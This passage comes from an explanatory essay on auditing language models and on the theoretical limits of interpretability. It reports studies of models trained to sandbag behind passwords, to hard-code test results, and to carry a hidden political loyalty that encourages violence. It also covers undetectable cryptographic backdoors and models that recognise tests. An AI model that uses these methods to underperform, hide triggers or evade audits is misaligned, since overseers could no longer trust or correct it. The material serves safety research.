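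An auditor can also fail to use the evidence a tool finds. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but Haiku kept asking general questions about code. With a target that was sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder's features raised Haiku's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15. A stronger auditor might get more out of the white-box tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to depend less on how a tool is packaged.

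### When the model explains itself

Internal evidence can add little if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation that cited other facts, and the rest learned no explanation. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 more.

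They also proved a limit on what a tool can add for an auditor who makes the best possible use of the evidence:

0 ≤ accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the mutual information between the tool's output and the model's next decision, given the decisions already seen, the model's explanation and the new input. If *I* is 0.02, measured in natural logarithms, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the model has explained its rule truthfully and in full, both *I* and the gain are zero.

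Asking the models to explain themselves worked at least as well as any white-box tool when their explanations were truthful. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the model's output score would change if a given input changed slightly. Vocabulary projection, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

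Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients mostly reflected which facts affected the decision, while the other readings mostly reflected which facts the model had been given. A tool's usefulness here depended on whether it detected the information the model used or only the information that was present. An auditor with more than ten queries might not need the weights even to find out which facts affected the decision, because changing one fact at a time and watching the decision gives similar information.

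### A loyalty that rarely shows

Several of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery, turn up in ordinary replies, but Lamerton and Roger tested a different behaviour that doesn't. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that, if acted on, would help that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't.

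They then audited these models, and four variants trained on different mixtures of data, with five black-box techniques, including prefilling. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and neither did those who also knew what kind of user would trigger it. Across the seven models and five techniques, auditors at the three lowest levels of knowledge detected no loyalty in 3,150 replies. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better at those levels. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the most successful technique detected the loyalty in 17% of replies from one model.

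An auditor could test politicians one by one, but would need many conversations for each combination of politician and circumstances. Machine B presented the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Lamerton and Roger didn't try any white-box tools. They think such tools might succeed, because simple probes have detected other models with hidden triggers, but their experiment shows only that black-box audits can fail. Reading the training data helped. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, a language model checked 100 random conversations and gave seven its highest rating for concern. Five of those seven were planted. When planted examples made up about 3%, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was planted. These samples are small, and an attacker could write examples that are harder to spot.

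### Models that pretend to be weak

Every trained model in the secret-loyalty audits had a secret loyalty. A real auditor also has to recognise models with no hidden behaviour, and this proved harder in a game that AISI ran with two partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of ability. A blue team had to identify which ones.

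Both sandbaggers did well only when the prompt contained a password. Cedar's password was a string of special tokens, and Oak's was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools. Without the password, they imitated a much weaker real model, so their mistakes looked natural. When Cedar was asked to count the instruments in a list that included five trombones, it answered 11 with the password and 8 without it, because it counted the trombones as one. The red team also gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

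The blue team had the weights from the start. In 160 hours, it read transcripts, varied the prompts and used probes for deception, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts and correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

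In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models, and its score rose to two out of five. It caught Cedar because training on a single correct answer sharply improved Cedar's results. It also cleared one model that wasn't sandbagging, but it reversed its earlier, correct classification of Oak. With more time it would probably have caught Oak too, since later tests showed that training on one correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement alone wasn't proof of it.

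Detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities may matter less to a developer than to an auditor. A developer who wants to know what a model can do needs its full performance, and training can reveal that whether or not the model was hiding any of it. Taylor, Black and colleagues caution that a model trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms to serve its own goals.

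### Which kind of access helps?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access before any of these audits took place. Their main argument is that queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions, whereas understanding the mechanism might. They define white-box access broadly, to include reading activations, using gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and fine-tuning (training the model further). They add outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

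AuditBench's best tools were black-box, but this is consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument. An auditor with the weights can still use every black-box tool, so extra access can't reduce what a perfect auditor would learn. It can still hurt an auditor with limited time, as honesty steering did. AuditBench also tested only some of the methods Casper and colleagues had in mind, leaving out fine-tuning and gradient-based searches for failures.

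The audits support some parts of their argument better than others. Lamerton and Roger's result is good evidence that black-box audits can miss a serious flaw, but auditors caught that flaw through access to the training data. Fine-tuning, the blue team's most effective method against sandbagging, doesn't require reading activations, and some companies sell it to customers who never see the weights. Gradients gave a small advantage in Pando when the models' explanations were missing or false.

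The evidence is weakest for reading activations, which is what most people mean by looking inside a model. Casper and colleagues use the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample replies. But a classifier can fail even when the activations contain that information, and it can succeed on a model that doesn't pander.

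Under their proposal, companies could keep their weights. An auditor could run white-box methods through an interface on the company's own servers, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They call the first option de facto white-box access and note that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an unsolved problem.

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. It concludes that white-box methods are a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere, such as written reasoning becoming less informative. According to Jordan Taylor's summary, developers are starting to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced techniques remain experimental and aren't ready for broad use where safety depends on them. The audits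 support the same conclusion, but they aren't fully independent evidence because three of the report's five authors also worked on the sandbagging game. AISI also warns that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so they can mislead any kind of audit.

### Planted flaws and unplanned ones

All these comparisons assume that a planted flaw resembles one that arises by accident. Cywiński and colleagues' first draft showed that a detail of the training can determine which method performs best. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this systematically on models with about a billion weights. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

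The models therefore behaved nearly the same, but white-box tools found the quirk much more easily in some than in others. Activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers instead worked the quirk into one stage of the model's normal training, which is closer to how an accidental flaw would arise. It was 16.3% for models that learned the quirk by imitating the replies of a model that had it.

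Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that Cywiński and colleagues had used, had no consistent effect. It made the quirk harder for the oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and made little difference in four. The best results came from comparing each model's activations with those of the original, but a company auditing a new model often has no version without the flaw. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that success on one model with a planted quirk is weak evidence of success on another.

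Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, look at a different kind of realism, namely how much of the original model survives when a flaw is planted. Planting a flaw can damage the rest of a model, and some published models had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. When they reanalysed 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, vocabulary projection revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of their general ability. So a model can be harder to read when its flaw was introduced more realistically, but easier when more of the original model survived. The link with general ability is only a correlation, and it didn't hold everywhere.

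Researchers planted biases in medical models, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had a language model audit 163 of the models. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made an age bias harder to find. Without white-box tools, the auditor did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

It isn't clear whether unplanned flaws would be easier or harder to find than these. The red team directly trained its sandbagging models to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might write those reasons down, or it might notice the auditors and resist them. Taylor thinks flaws a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to catch, and gives the sandbagging models that were hardest to detect as an example.

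The ranking of the tools could also change for unplanned flaws, which might give neither type of tool the advantage it had in AuditBench. Black-box tools benefited there if the target models were repeating their training documents, and white-box tools benefited wherever narrow training had left obvious traces in the activations. A fairer comparison would use a model with a flaw that training had produced by accident and the developer had discovered only later, and give it to auditors who hadn't heard about the flaw.

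## Which limits would remain with better tools?

Several of the failures in these audits came from immature tools, and researchers may yet fix them. Other obstacles are mathematical, so better engineering alone wouldn't remove them. A network can have several explanations that fit the evidence equally well, the search for an explanation can take more computing time than anyone has, and a dishonest developer can use cryptography to hide a flaw.

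### Two explanations of one network

Exclusive-or is a function of two bits, *a* and *b*, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to write it is "*a* or *b*, but not both". Another is "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ:

| *a* | *b* | *p*: *a* or *b* | *q*: both | *r*: *a* without *b* | *s*: *b* without *a* | Exclusive-or |
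|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody could tell from outside which formula a machine used, any more than they could tell Machine A from Machine C. Opening the machine settles the matter if it contains only one of them. But suppose a network has four hidden neurons that compute *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and an output neuron that gives 1 whenever

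*p* − *q* + *r* + *s* > ½

The total is 2 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so the network computes exclusive-or. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to set every neuron outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden neurons, six pass this test on all four inputs. The smallest are the pair *p* and *q*, which follows the first formula, and the pair *r* and *s*, which follows the second. They are the same size, so a preference for small circuits doesn't help choose between them.

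*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for stricter statistical standards in the field, proves a similar result for a network with two identical pathways. It scores an explanation *e* by its error on a chosen range of questions about the network:

*L*(*e*) = the average difference between the network's answer and the answer that *e* predicts

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest score. If the questions cover only the network's normal output, all six sets of neurons score a perfect 0. But researchers can also ask what the network outputs when they force a neuron to take a particular value. If both inputs are 0 and they force *r* to 1, the network outputs 1, which a circuit made of *p* and *q* alone doesn't predict. Once the questions cover such changes to every neuron, only the full set of four still scores 0, so the correct description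 is that the network computes exclusive-or in two ways at once.

More questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, so better experiments can sometimes resolve this kind of ambiguity. The right experiment was easy to choose here because the whole network fits in one line. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

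### Every explanation of a very small network

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues measured how common this ambiguity is. They trained multilayer perceptrons on exclusive-or and other logical functions, keeping the networks small enough for a program to test every candidate explanation. They followed the two strategies that interpretability researchers use. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts mean. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out.

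Neither strategy led to a unique answer. For one small network trained on exclusive-or, the program found 85 circuits that made no errors, and each had more than 500 possible interpretations on average. Uniqueness failed in four ways:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour.
- A single circuit had several interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network perfectly when the researchers intervened on it.
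- A single algorithm matched several different parts of the network's activations.

The four-neuron network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. If the circuit consists of *p*, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, and *q*, which is 1 when both are, its output neuron could mean "*p* but not *q*" or "*p* differs from *q*". These interpretations disagree only when *p* is 0 and *q* is 1, which never happens when the network runs normally. Forcing that combination makes the network output 0, so the first interpretation is right. A researcher who had only watched the network run normally would have no reason to prefer it.

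These counts depend on the tests candidates had to pass, so stricter tests would lower them. They also come from networks with only a few neurons. Still, a larger network usually has many more candidates, and nobody can check them all.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as the right circuit, they would still have to find it. A network with 300 neurons has more than 10^90 sets of neurons that might be the circuit. Many search problems have shortcuts, so a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether circuit discovery has such shortcuts.

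In a multilayer perceptron, a sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that produces the network's output on its own. If each neuron is treated as a separate part, finding a sufficient circuit of at most a given size for a single known input is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but a quick way to find one for every network would also provide quick solutions to thousands of other problems that have none so far. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

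Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder still. 100 binary inputs have about 10^30 possible combinations, so even checking a proposed circuit can take too long. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

| Task | For known inputs | For all possible inputs | Getting close to the best answer |
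|---|---|---|---|
| Find a small sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete, under standard assumptions | Hard |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard | Hard |
| Find a few neurons that carry one input's output over to others when copied | NP-complete | At least as hard | Hard |
| Find a few neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit | At least as hard as NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete | Hard |
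| Find neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not another | Quick | Unknown | Not applicable |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Quick | Unknown | Not applicable |

Under the usual assumptions, no efficient method for the tasks marked "hard" in the last column can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, or as close to the best as a user likes. Allowing the method to fail occasionally doesn't help. The tasks stay hard even when the network has few layers and the researcher wants only a small circuit.

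The last task in the table is a useful compromise. A program can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the final removal form a sufficient circuit. That circuit needs the last neuron removed, but many of the others may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method, ACDC, works in much the same way, so it is better suited to finding circuits like these than to finding the smallest ones.

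All these results describe the worst case. They show that no quick method works for every perceptron, including those built to be difficult. Training might produce networks that are easier to analyze. Similarly, the satisfiability problem, a logic puzzle, is also NP-complete, but software often solves it quickly in practice. Researchers can translate the NP-complete tasks in the table into satisfiability problems and use the same software.

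Adolfi and colleagues say that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but that the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often give conflicting or unfaithful circuits. This is fairly weak evidence about trained networks, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem. The worst-case theorems are therefore a reason not to expect a general method, but they don't show that researchers will fail on a particular model.

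A researcher may not need the smallest circuit. Once someone has proposed a circuit, others can try to certify it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Hadad and colleagues that uses mathematical verification to guarantee that a given circuit stays faithful when its inputs change slightly. The guarantee covers only these small changes, not all possible inputs.

### Flaws hidden by cryptography

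A deliberately hidden flaw can be much harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse the model's decision by making a tiny change to an application.

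A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test gives almost the same results on models with and without it. In symbols, for every efficient test *T*,

| Pr(*T* accuses a backdoored model) − Pr(*T* accuses a clean model) |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as a security setting *n* grows. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in two situations:

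- If the examiner can only send queries, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier. The examiner can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- If the examiner has the complete network and its training data, the trainer can still hide a backdoor from every efficient test, but the proof covers only certain simple training methods. It assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, have no efficient solution.

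The guarantee would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve those problems. The second result also doesn't cover the training of large language models, but it does show that access to the weights isn't always enough to expose a backdoor.

Both results assume a trainer who creates a key and deliberately builds the backdoor around it. Nobody creates such a key in ordinary training, so these theorems don't show that accidental flaws must be very hard to find, though they may be for other reasons.

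*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers attackers who install a trigger only through the labels on training examples, which tell the model when to misbehave. If the attack succeeds, the model has in effect learned to recognise the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples of the same kind could repeat the training and get a detector about as accurate as the backdoor. A trigger too complicated for any efficient method to learn can't be installed this way, because the model couldn't learn it either.

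Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was simple, the attacker and the defender both succeeded, given enough examples. When Kaneko chose a secret as hard to recover as a cryptographic key, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko proved that learning a trigger from examples is no harder for the defender than for the attacker, but the defender must first get the examples, and having the weights doesn't supply them. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, for instance, had no examples of the conversations that brought out a model's secret loyalty.

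### Finding structure in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results with methods common at the time. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

Interpretability methods can give seemingly meaningful results even on networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes one such test on BERT, an older language model. Researchers trained probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive, then did the same on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on the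 random copies.

The probes on the random copies had real patterns to find, because a random network still turns different words into different vectors. A probe can learn which vectors go with words like "awful". As with Fatima's looped model, its success may come from the input alone.

Random copies give researchers a better standard of comparison than guessing. If *k* of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

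*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

is the usual measure of how surprising the trained network's score would be if it were no different from the others. With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. A second test in the same paper looked for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. There, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies.

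Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described some of the features, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions identified the words that activated those features. In many settings, the descriptions did about as well for random models as for trained ones. However, features in the random models usually responded to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range.

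In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov randomised parts of the autoencoder, such as the directions of its features, and applied it to real activations. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to interpret, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also close for finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and for changing a model's behaviour by editing features (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation.

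None of this proves that the features found in Claude are illusions. The feature for 6 plus 9, for example, led to a specific and correct prediction about the year in a citation, which an arbitrary direction would be very unlikely to do. But a good average score isn't evidence for a feature if random directions would score almost as well.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

If researchers choose between explanations by measuring how faithful each one is, their choice can depend on the measure they use. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures for explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. They prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

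Two of the measures work by deleting words. If *x* is the input, *R* the highlighted words and *s* the model's score for its answer, then

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only the words in *R*)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the words in *R*)

A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the highlighted words are enough to get the same answer. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the model needed them. (The third measure tests whether numerical weights on the words predict how the score changes.)

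Suppose a model gives the phrase "not only good" a score of 0.9 for being positive. It gives "good" 0.9 as well, "not good" 0.1, and both "only" and "not only" 0.5. One explanation highlights "good" and another highlights "only":

| Highlighted word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| "only" | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

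"Good" scores higher on sufficiency, while "only" scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it turns the phrase into an insult. The measures disagree because they test different things, not because either is wrong, and "faithful" could reasonably refer to either. Circuits can have the same problem. In the four-neuron network, *p* and *q* are enough to compute exclusive-or, but removing them doesn't change the output because *r* and *s* can still compute it.

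Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation can help settle which measure to use. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. They examined a bank's proposed method for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the method's choices but left others open, so context doesn't always settle the disagreement.

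### Is it enough to predict and intervene?

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts what a model will do and lets people change it. This is reasonable for practical goals. Someone who only wants to know the output of the four-neuron network can use either formula. But the two circuits predict different results if someone disables *r*, so a choice between them that made no difference in testing can matter later.

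Intervention tests can also be too easy to pass. In a common test, researchers choose an algorithm and a translation between its variables and the network's activations. They copy a translated value from a run on one input into a run on another, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that those activations can lead to every possible output. A complex enough translation can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself and select an activation that produces the required output.

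Sutter and colleagues also did this in practice. On the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John giving someone a drink, they reached 100% accuracy with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids the problem, but the test may then miss information that a model stores in another form. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a translation should be.

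This weakens the evidence from some interventions more than others. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", they used directions calculated from ordinary text and didn't adjust them to make the swap work. A result like that is much harder to get from a network that doesn't represent animals. Sutter and colleagues also found that the translation could be simpler for models that had trained longer, so a simple translation that works is still informative.

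### Combining criteria or accepting several explanations

Another reply is to require an explanation to pass several tests. Extra tests rule out some candidates, as forcing neurons to new values did in the exclusive-or network, but they help less if they share a weakness. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders came close to trained ones on three different measures, so requiring good scores on all three would not have ruled them out. And if two tests rank explanations in opposite order, someone still has to decide which test matters more.

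Several explanations might instead all be true. Different circuits could carry out the same mechanism, in which case the choice between them wouldn't matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C D and later A B C, the answer was D. The researchers varied how common the tokens were and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits.

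The models seem to have handled rare and common tokens in much the same way, even though their circuits had different connections and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. The connections found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups did at least 99% as well as the full circuits. The researchers also ran the same tests on small models trained to follow two rules that used different components. The tests detected the difference, so the method can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

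Accepting several circuits is a good answer in this case, because they appear to be partial maps of one mechanism. The tests could have missed differences in accuracy of up to about 1 to 3 percentage points, and any differences inside a component. Accepting several explanations doesn't work when they conflict. "The network uses only *p* and *q*" and "the network uses only *r* and *s*" can't both be true, even though each circuit computes exclusive-or.

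Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one correct explanation, made up of the computations it actually performs on the concepts it has learned. For the four-neuron network, that explanation includes both pathways. Their view fits the mathematics, but researchers still need experiments that can identify the correct explanation. Until such experiments exist, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. A complete report is often impossible, since Adolfi and colleagues show that even counting a network's sufficient circuits is intractable in general.

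Accepting an imperfect circuit shortens the search, because a program can quickly find a circuit that is larger than necessary. But none of these replies helps against a cryptographic backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem covers every efficient test, including any practical combination of predictions and interventions, so a model with such a backdoor would pass them all.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" suggests two ways to protect a model without detecting the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the company followed an agreed procedure. This works if the bank is only buying computing power, but it is much harder if the company also designs the training. Alternatively, the bank could add random noise to each application before the model sees it, which can stop a tiny change from triggering the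 backdoor. The bank would need to know how large that change might be, and a company that knew about the noise could build a backdoor triggered by a larger change.
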